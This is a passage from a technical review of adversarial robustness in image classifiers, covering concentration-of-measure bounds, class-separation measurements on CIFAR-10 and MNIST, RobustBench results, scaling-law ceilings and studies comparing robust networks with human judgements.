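| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone labels 85% of test photographs correctly. A robust network gets 9%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. The first 16 components are strong enough for a robust network to fit many of the training photographs, but what it learns from them generalises poorly to new ones.

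This is good evidence that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, and that the faintest of these are largely redundant. Removing components 513 to 3,072 lowers a standard network's clean accuracy only from 94% to 91%, and lowers the robust network's certified accuracy by one point. Losing access to these components therefore cannot account for most of the difference between 93.2% clean accuracy and 76.8%. The first 512 components may contain other fragile patterns, and a robust network may also need more photographs to learn the patterns that remain.

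### Why two binarised datasets behave differently

If binary pixels remove the need for extra data, binarised CIFAR-10 ought to be as easy as binarised MNIST, and it isn't. In the subset tests of Ding and colleagues, the two responded differently to the number of training images. Their adversarially trained networks also differed in how well they generalised from the full training sets:

| Dataset version | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Robust generalisation gap | Same gap without attacks |
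| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, binarised | 100.0% | 98.1% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| MNIST, smoothed (s = 8) | 85.3% | 83.1% | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 90.3% | 43.2% | 47.1 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 99.9% | 79.7% | 20.2 | 19.9 |

On binarised CIFAR-10, as at saturation level 16, almost the whole gap remains without an attack. Binarising has removed the need for extra data to achieve robustness, but not the need for data to learn the task itself.

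An explanation based on data therefore has to separate the examples needed for clean accuracy from the extra ones needed for robustness. The first number depends on how clearly the images reveal their class, and the second on the pixel values and the budget. In the Bernoulli model, if τ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, each feature reveals less about the class, and a learner needs about 19 examples instead of one for the same clean accuracy. Rounding still makes the classifier robust without more examples, but it can't reduce the 19 to one. A photograph of a cat in eight colours would correspond to a low τ and a binarised digit to a high one.

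Binarising also changes how much data standard training needs. The gap between training and test accuracy is 5.0 points on the original CIFAR-10 photographs and 19.6 on the binarised ones. Without shading, the network has fewer clues to the class and would presumably need more photographs. Saturation thus reduces the data needed for robustness but, at its highest levels, increases the data needed for accuracy.

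A lack of data explains the results on smoothed digits poorly. From the original digits to the most heavily smoothed ones, robust accuracy falls by 12 points on the test set and 14 points on the training set, so the gap between the two shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.2. Since the network already fails on attacked digits it has trained on, more data could hardly add more than those 2.2 points. A network four times as wide did only slightly better, resisting attacks on 88.7% of the training digits and 83.8% of the test digits. Either this kind of training can't find a robust classifier for heavily smoothed digits, or an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.3 can erase too much of what distinguishes them.

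## Measurements of how close the classes are

If two pictures of different classes lie within twice the attacker's budget of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, so no classifier can label both correctly. Some researchers have used proofs based on the geometry of high-dimensional space to argue that nearly every image must lie close to a class boundary. Researchers who measured distances in real datasets found the classes farther apart than those proofs suggest.

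### Why most points lie near a boundary

Ding and colleagues give an example in which an image's label depends on the sum of its 3,072 uniformly distributed pixel values. Two images are typically about 22.6 apart in ℓ2 distance, but about 95% of images lie within 0.57 of the boundary between classes, because tiny changes to every pixel value add up.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and it holds for every possible boundary. Let A be any region that fills at least half the cube of possible images, and let A_ε be that region enlarged to include every point within ℓ2 distance ε of it. Ding and colleagues use the bound

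P(A_ε) ≥ Φ( ε√(2π) + Φ⁻¹(P(A)) ) ≥ 1 − e^(−πε²)

where P is a share of the cube and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If a classifier labels half the cube "cat", then at ε = 1 at least 95.7% of the cube is a cat or lies within reach of one. The bound doesn't mention the number of dimensions. But the distance between two random images grows with the number of dimensions, so a change of length 1 becomes relatively smaller.

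### Ten equal classes in the cube

Ding and colleagues apply the bound to images spread evenly over the cube, with ten classes of equal size. They assume a classifier that makes no errors on clean images and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (about 2.3/255 per value on a CIFAR-10 image).

For any one class, the other nine fill 90% of the cube, so P(A) = 0.9 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The attack budget adds 0.5 × √(2π) = 1.25, and Φ(2.53) = 0.994. At most 0.56% of the cube is therefore both in this class and out of the attacker's reach. The total over ten classes is at most 5.6%, so an attacker can change the label of at least 94% of images. The simpler bound, 1 − e^(−πε²), is too weak here because it allows up to 46% of the cube to be safe for each class, and each class fills only 10%.

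A similar calculation for a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions gives 97% at a budget of 0.09. Ding and colleagues take this to mean that data spread over a cube are more robust than data spread over a ball, and suggest that CIFAR-10 may be more like the ball. But the cube is much larger than the ball. Points in the cube typically lie at a distance of 16 from its centre, compared with about 1 for nearly all points in the ball. Enlarging the ball 16 times to match raises the budget from 0.09 to 1.44, almost three times the budget used for the cube.

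The theorem is much weaker for the ℓ∞ attacks used in most of the experiments above. An ℓ∞ budget of ε permits every change of ℓ2 length ε, so the same formula applies, but at 8/255 it guarantees only that 13% of images are vulnerable, or 6.3% for two equal classes. The two-class guarantee cannot be improved at this budget, because it equals the robust error in Ding and colleagues' example where a single pixel determines the label. Geometry alone therefore does not force a robust error close to the 57% of their CIFAR-10 network, even for evenly spread data.

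### Bounded densities and smooth generators

Real images don't fill the cube evenly, and Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced that assumption with a weaker one. They require only that no part of the cube be more than U times as dense in images of a class as it would be if the class were spread evenly. In a slightly simplified form, their result is that for any class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, the share of images that are both correctly labelled and safe from attack is at most

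U · e^(−πε²)

U is 1 for evenly spread images but can be enormous for real ones. If each of the 3,072 values in a class could vary over only half its range, the class would occupy 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. Real classes probably occupy a far smaller share of the cube, because neighbouring pixels in real pictures are strongly correlated.

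Shafahi and colleagues recognise this and argue that the density of the data matters more than the number of pixels. They enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a block and proved that the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best classifier grows in proportion to the image's width. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, while networks with standard training became far easier to fool on enlarged digits. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values, were much easier to attack than digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to photographs being more varied and thus less densely packed. The comparison rules out the number of dimensions as the cause, but the near-binary pixels of the digits could explain the difference as well as density does.

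In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) instead assumed that images come from a smooth generator, which turns d random numbers into an image. A small change to the numbers changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class makes up more than half the data, a change of length 2L is enough to alter the label of more than 80% of images, whatever the classifier. When images have a typical length of √d and L is 1, this change is a fifth of an image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

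Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 random inputs to get figures for CIFAR-10. The bound implied that a quarter of its images must be vulnerable to a change of at most 10% of the image's length. An adversarially trained network was vulnerable on a quarter of images at 0.2%, and a standard one at 0.02%. Both networks were therefore far less robust than the bound allows, so the bound cannot explain why they failed. Fawzi and colleagues also point out that, by the same argument, if people really do resist small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs.

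### Measuring concentration in MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested real datasets directly for concentration. Any imperfect classifier has an error region, the set of images it labels wrongly, and an attack succeeds if it moves an image into that region. If images were strongly concentrated, every region containing even 1% of them would lie close to almost all the rest, and robustness would be impossible. The researchers therefore searched for an error region with as few images as possible nearby.

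For ℓ∞ attacks they grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, drew a box around each cluster and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then counted how many test images lay inside the region or within the budget of it:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Test images in the error region | Test images in or within reach of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
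| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, concentration would allow a classifier with about 94% clean accuracy and 82% robust accuracy. Mahloujifar and colleagues also matched the size of the region to the clean error of networks trained by Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the estimated minimum robust error was 29%, while the real network's was 53%. On MNIST, the figures were much closer, at 8.3% and 10.7%, and the researchers concluded that the MNIST network was near the limit.

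A later result contradicts that conclusion about MNIST. Kaulen and colleagues certified a network in 2026 that has a robust error of at most 6.0% at the same budget and a clean error of 1.5%, so the limit must be lower than the estimate. The estimate can be too high because the search may miss a better region than the one it finds.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched for error regions that lie on one side of a flat boundary. The darkest 5% of photographs, for example, would form such a region. If average brightness followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15, an attacker who darkened every pixel value by 8/255 could bring only another 2.6% of photographs into it. For CIFAR-10, the best flat boundaries they found raised the estimate of the robust accuracy that concentration permits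 at 8/255 from about 82% to above 93%.

Real networks tend to fail on ambiguous photographs, so a classifier that errs only on dark ones is rather artificial. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore restricts the search to error regions with uncertain labels, which lowers the estimated limits for CIFAR-10 in every setting. The realistic limit is below 93%, but how far below depends on which errors count as realistic.

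These studies count an attack as successful if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the altered image, so a classifier that never errs has no adversarial examples. The usual test compares the classifier's label with the label of the original image instead. The two tests agree only if no change within the budget alters what the image shows. The measurements therefore show that a few mistakes need not make every image vulnerable, but this conclusion assumes that the classes themselves are far enough apart.

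### The closest pairs of images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* tests that assumption with a simple measurement. For every training image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image of a different class in ℓ∞ distance. They did the same for every test image, again searching among the training images. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Twice the budget | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
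| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed twice the budget. This holds for MNIST even at the larger budget of 0.3, because its classes are more than 0.6 apart. The figures exclude a few bad images. In SVHN, for example, the researchers removed three of 73,257 training images, two of which were copies of one picture with different labels.

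Ding and colleagues tested whether the distance between classes explains robustness, but rejected ℓ∞ distance as a measure because it is close to 1 for nearly every pair of images. Its average therefore barely differs between datasets. But an attacker can make two images indistinguishable only if they are close at every pixel value, so a single such pair from different classes would rule out a perfectly robust classifier. In CIFAR-10, even the closest pair from different classes differs by 54 brightness steps at some pixel value, while an attacker who alters both images can close a gap of only 16.

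The proof that such a gap allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust uses a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class. Suppose classes are at least 2r apart. An unaltered image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every other class. After a change of less than r, it is less than r from the cats and still more than r from the other classes, so the classifier still labels it a cat. If the CIFAR-10 separation of 0.212 held for all photographs of these classes, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation limit, and clean and robust accuracy could both be 100%.

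This is strong evidence that cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 remain distinguishable under the usual budget. The original photographs were already far enough apart, so a lack of separation cannot explain why saturation raised robust accuracy from 43% to 79%.

The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, though, and the smallest distance between classes can shrink but not grow as more images are added. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that very close pairs must be rare if none appears among the test images. That is reasonable for a test set of 10,000 photographs, where a few unseen close pairs would hardly affect accuracy.

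### Smoothness and dropout

The classifier in the proof changes its scores slowly as an image changes. Yang and colleagues suspected that trained networks fail because their outputs change too fast, so they measured the steepest change they could find within the budget around each test image and averaged the results. A lower figure means a smoother network. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training to limit overfitting. The CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy under ten steps of PGD, include these:

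| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Steepness | Robust generalisation gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 | 49.9 |
| Adversarial, with dropout | 85.2% | 43.1% | 32 | 44.1 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 | 42.7 |
| TRADES, weight 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8 | 26.5 |

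Robust networks are much smoother than the standard one, but smoothness alone does not make a network robust. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss during training, produced a network almost as smooth as the adversarially trained one, but with half the robust accuracy. A smooth network can still give the wrong label, or have class scores so close that a small change reverses their order.

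Dropout helped TRADES more than it helped ordinary adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it cut the robust generalisation gap of TRADES by 16 points and raised robust accuracy by almost 4, but clean accuracy remained 9 points below standard training. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where it raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 3 from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy, so the gap between TRADES and standard training shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6.

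Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. The dropout results support part of this, since a change in training alone reduced the trade-off, but those results don't show that better training could eliminate the trade-off with the same number of photographs.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

Separation is one condition for robustness, and another concerns how much space each class occupies. To be safe, an image must lie well inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class, but in many dimensions very little of a region is well inside it. In a ball of radius 1 with 3,072 dimensions, the points more than 0.01 from the surface make up only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. Pal and colleagues turned this into a theorem. A robust classifier can exist only if nearly all images of at least one class fit into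 a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n:

volume ≤ C · e^(−an)

The rate a depends on the attacker's budget, and C is a constant. Classes that meet this condition are called localised. Localisation alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because two tiny classes can lie side by side. Localised classes that are also far enough apart allow a robust classifier.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested whether real classes are localised and whether robustness follows. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subjects. They used three datasets: pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food dishes, and AI-generated pictures for which a network must identify which of ten image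 generators made each one.

To estimate the volume of a class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. The quantity e^(−λ) is then the box's average width per dimension (a geometric mean):

| Collection | λ at 32 × 32 pixels | λ at 96 × 96 pixels | Average width at 32 × 32 | Average width at 96 × 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
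| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Classes are strongly localised at every image size, and more so at higher resolution. Because the images have so many dimensions, even a region 0.45 wide in each dimension has a tiny volume.

Some of the increase may come from the method. The largest images had 27,648 values, and computing a class's volume requires more images than that, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. For the seeds, this meant about 100 versions of each of 300 pictures. When there are barely more images than dimensions, the images hardly vary in some directions, purely by chance. For 30,000 independent images with normally distributed values, this would account for a little under 0.4 of the 2.1 rise in λ for the seeds,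 though the error could be larger for altered copies. Much of the localisation is also found in the collection as a whole. For all the seed pictures together, λ rises from 0.43 to 2.31, so pictures of seeds in general occupy a tiny part of the cube, and each kind of seed occupies a smaller part of that.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then trained 192 networks on pictures from 64 to 400 pixels wide, covering four architectures with standard training and three defences. For each network they measured how large a change was needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The table converts the published results for the most robust network at each size into a typical change per colour value, in steps of 1/255, and a total ℓ2 length:

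| Image width in pixels | Food, change per value | Food, total length | AI-generated, change per value | AI-generated, total length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 128 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Attacks become less visible as resolution rises. The mean squared change falls about sixfold for food and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures. The total length of the change does not fall, because it is spread over 39 times as many values. "Easier" therefore means a smaller change to each pixel, which makes an attack hard to see.

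These results are stronger evidence against concentration of measure than against the other explanations. Its theorems require classes spread widely through the cube, but the measured classes are so compact that the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which guarantees nothing. If compact classes were enough to make trained networks robust, robustness should have improved with resolution, but it got worse.

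The extra pixels cannot be a fundamental obstacle either, because a classifier can remove them by averaging, as with enlarged digits. A classifier that shrank the large food pictures to 64 pixels wide and then applied the more robust small-image network should withstand a change of about 4.5 steps per value, compared with 1.9 for the best network trained on the large pictures. Its clean accuracy would probably be lower, as was typical of networks on small images.

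The loss of robustness is therefore better explained by what networks learn from the finer detail. That detail may contain more of the fragile but predictive patterns that Tsipras, Ilyas and their colleagues described. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the task probably depends on faint traces left by each generator. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest something similar about weak cues, but leave open whether the main cause is the data's geometry or the networks' design.

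### A classifier that exists but is hard to learn

Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network that withstood PGD on about 93% of the CIFAR-10 photographs in its training set and 43.5% of those in the test set. Networks can therefore come close to the robust classifier that class separation makes possible, at least on the images they were trained on.

The classifier in the separation proof uses the distance to every possible image of each class, but a real learner has only its training images to compare against. A new photograph of a cat may be at least as close to a training dog as to any training cat, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. Preventing this by adding training images could take an exponential number of them in the worst case.

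Even a collection of randomly labelled photographs would pass the separation test, as long as no two photographs with different labels were nearly identical. A classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust on that collection, but nothing in the collection would help to label a new photograph.

The concentration estimates have the same limitation. Mahloujifar and colleagues found an error region with few images nearby, but they did not find a network that makes its mistakes only there, and they warn that finding one may be infeasible. In Prach and Lampert's artificial task, any two inputs with different labels differ by the full range of at least one feature, so the classes are as far apart as they can be in ℓ∞ distance. Even so, no method can learn the task robustly from a realistic number of examples.

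## How large the trade-off is across published models

Researchers have published about a hundred defended CIFAR-10 networks since 2018, enough to check how much improvements in training have reduced the trade-off. Most of them appear on RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up. It scores every network with AutoAttack and lowers the score if someone finds a stronger attack.

### The average cost

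In July 2026 Bunzel took all 186 robust models on the leaderboard and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The averages were:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Accuracy cost, all matches | Accuracy cost, exact matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 |
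| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 |

At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the models lose an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy, close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' network lost in 2017. The average includes four failed defences, out of 98 models, with robust accuracy below 2%. These four gave up little clean accuracy (they score between 89% and 94%), so including them slightly understates the loss that accompanies robustness. Without them, the mean robust accuracy would be 55.7%.

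The measured loss of clean accuracy also depends on the ordinary network chosen for comparison. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published clean accuracy for the exact design and used the figure for a related design. The reference for the large WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is 95.34%, taken from a much smaller network. WideResNet-28-10 is also much smaller, and its reference is 96.0%. The larger network would probably do at least as well as that, so its loss is probably understated. References for the exact design are also imprecise, since the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench scores only 94.78%.

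The loss of accuracy is almost twice as large on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even among exact matches. Pixel values can hardly explain the difference, since both datasets contain photographs of the same size and kind and researchers use the same perturbation budget for both. But CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so each has a tenth as many training photographs and the model has to learn finer distinctions.

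### The best scores

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, but the robust figure is too high. An added step called MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the network's internal activations. RobustBench reports that an attack that replaced this step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients lowered robust accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without MeanSparse has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, so the step seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the network more robust.

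Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented that simpler network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first on the leaderboard in June 2026. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reported a stronger result of 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others.

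The transformer loses 20.8 points of accuracy under attack, about half the 43.1 points that Mądry and colleagues' network loses under the same attack. Its clean accuracy is also slightly higher than the 95.2% their standard network reached. Robust training still seems to lower clean accuracy, though. The best standard networks now score 99.5%, and the same transformer would probably also do better without attacks in its training.

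### What raised the scores

Most of the improvement came from generated training images. A diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into pictures, can produce millions of new cats and lorries in the style of CIFAR-10. The RobustBench entries for one design, WideResNet-70-16, show the effect:

| Year | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
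| 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together, and the quality of the images evidently mattered as well as their number. These networks also differed in other training details, but Wu and colleagues changed only the share of generated images in each training batch. Without generated images, a smaller version of their transformer had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. With 90% generated images, it had 94.40% and 73.77%. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the gain of about 17 points on both measures is probably larger than it would be for other designs.

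This is good evidence that a shortage of training examples causes much of the trade-off on CIFAR-10. But the generators usually learn from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so the extra images contain little new information about the ten classes. They may help mainly because the generator has learned which variations between images are natural, and a classifier can learn this more easily from millions of examples than from 50,000.

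Larger networks and longer training helped less. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a larger transformer raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, and training the smaller one three times as long raised it to 72.52%. Using the larger transformer and training five times as long gave 74.97%. A smaller network can also do better with the same amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the computation used for an earlier record-setting model with 267 million parameters, but trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images. Its robust accuracy was 71.59%, about a point higher than the earlier model's.

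### Why a leaderboard can hide the trade-off

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's survey average 93.65% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98 models. This does not show that robustness improves clean accuracy, because the leading models also have more training images, more parameters and longer training, any of which can raise both. Some of them also combine several networks. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the smallest drop in clean accuracy, 0.11 points, is for one such system, which Bunzel compares with a single ordinary network.

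Measuring the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy requires changing one setting at a time. Wu and colleagues, who trained with generated images, varied the weight in TRADES that favours stability over clean accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and did not improve robust accuracy (71.22% to 70.69%). In the original TRADES experiment, which used no generated images, raising the weight from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by five. With enough generated images, the higher weights seem to lower clean accuracy without improving robust accuracy. The trade-off must return at some weight below 2, since a weight of zero is standard training, but Wu and colleagues did not test where.

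Published scores also come from a selected group of models, because researchers rarely submit models that fail to improve on earlier ones. Years of comparing models on the same 10,000 test photographs may also have favoured methods that happen to suit those photographs.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the losses on attacked test images. For a perfect generator, one formula is

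L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that would still remain, and it is higher for poorer generators. For a perfect generator, E is 0.48 in one version of the formula and 0.52 in another, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

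Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. Their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

The estimate therefore extrapolates the trend by almost nine orders of magnitude, and small errors in the fitted curve could move the ceiling by several points. It also assumes WideResNets and the training method of the time, so it does not rule out a higher ceiling for a better method. Wu and colleagues' transformer is 1.3 points more robust than the best WideResNet, but this difference is too small to test the prediction.

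### Attacked photographs that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack itself partly caused the ceiling, because some attacked photographs might no longer match their labels. They took the 2,629 test photographs that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and had three members of the team and GPT-4 label the attacked versions. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly. If they also labelled correctly all 7,371 photographs that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

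The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. This is lower than the people's error rate of roughly 10%, because some people mislabelled images that others labelled correctly. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, both could label an attacked horse as a deer. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

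The human figure is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the attacks targeted the network. An attacker who could target a person's vision directly might cause more errors. The figure also comes from only three members of the research team, who misread some of the photographs even before the attack.

Still, the study exposes a weakness in the argument from class separation. Yang and colleagues showed that no attacker with this budget can turn two CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes into the same picture. But an attacked photograph of a horse can look like a deer without matching any deer in the dataset. A perfectly robust classifier would have to label it a horse, and people would disagree. Some of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from the budget, as Jacobsen and colleagues had found for MNIST at a budget of 0.3.

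A larger study gives reason to doubt that robust networks are gradually coming to see as people do, which the match between the two 90% figures might suggest. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

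Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another of the four. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given answer, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer test compared people with 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. These models matched individual people's answers 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched each other's 81.3% of the time. Robust networks therefore place class boundaries differently from people, at least on pictures designed to find such differences.

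### How many dimensions a "cat" has

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) proposed a geometric reason why networks remain fragile. They defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. The manifold for "cat" includes many photographs of cats, but also a vast number of patterns that look like noise to people. If the manifold extends in nearly every direction of image space, any picture, including one of a dog, is likely to lie close to it.

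To sample the set, they started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and directions with little variance add little to d. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest, d is 50. If they vary in only two directions, with nine times as much variance in one as in the other, d is 100/82, or about 1.2.

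For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust ones. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, showed the same trend. In the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes began to look like dogs, horses or deer.

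Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust without reducing these dimensions. Their causal evidence comes from a simplified model in which the set is a randomly placed ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension increases from a few to 3,072, the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker who changes every value by 8/255, the usual limit, moves an image by only 1.74. The model therefore predicts that fragility grows with dimension, but not that attacks within that limit succeed.

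For real networks the evidence is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce dimensions, so adversarial training may have made them robust and lowered the dimensions as a side effect. The measure may also partly reflect fragility itself. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is so fragile that it confidently classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, the samples will still be nearly pure noise and will have nearly 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues saw something similar in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, where the set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

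The 90% confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Standard networks are often at least 95% confident on photographs they label correctly, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident. The examples that pass the threshold for a robust network are therefore unusually clear and may vary in fewer ways.

A network can also be fairly robust with many dimensions. One with 43.21% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to that of the standard network. The rounding classifier for binarised photographs is a more extreme case. Rounding would not stop the network behind it from confidently classifying black-and-white noise as cats, and its number of dimensions would presumably remain high. A direct test would be to train networks to have fewer dimensions without training them on attacks, then measure their robust accuracy. The study also doesn't address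 why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

### A training method aimed at the trade-off

Other researchers have tried to reduce the trade-off without extra images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) began by weakening the training attacks on the photographs nearest to a network's decision boundary, those it labels correctly but mislabels after an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. This improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robust accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other photographs made the network much less robust.

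Their method therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently, then attacks both and blends the results. A second training goal is for the network's output for this blend to match its outputs for the two copies before the attack, blended in the same proportions. This encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes.

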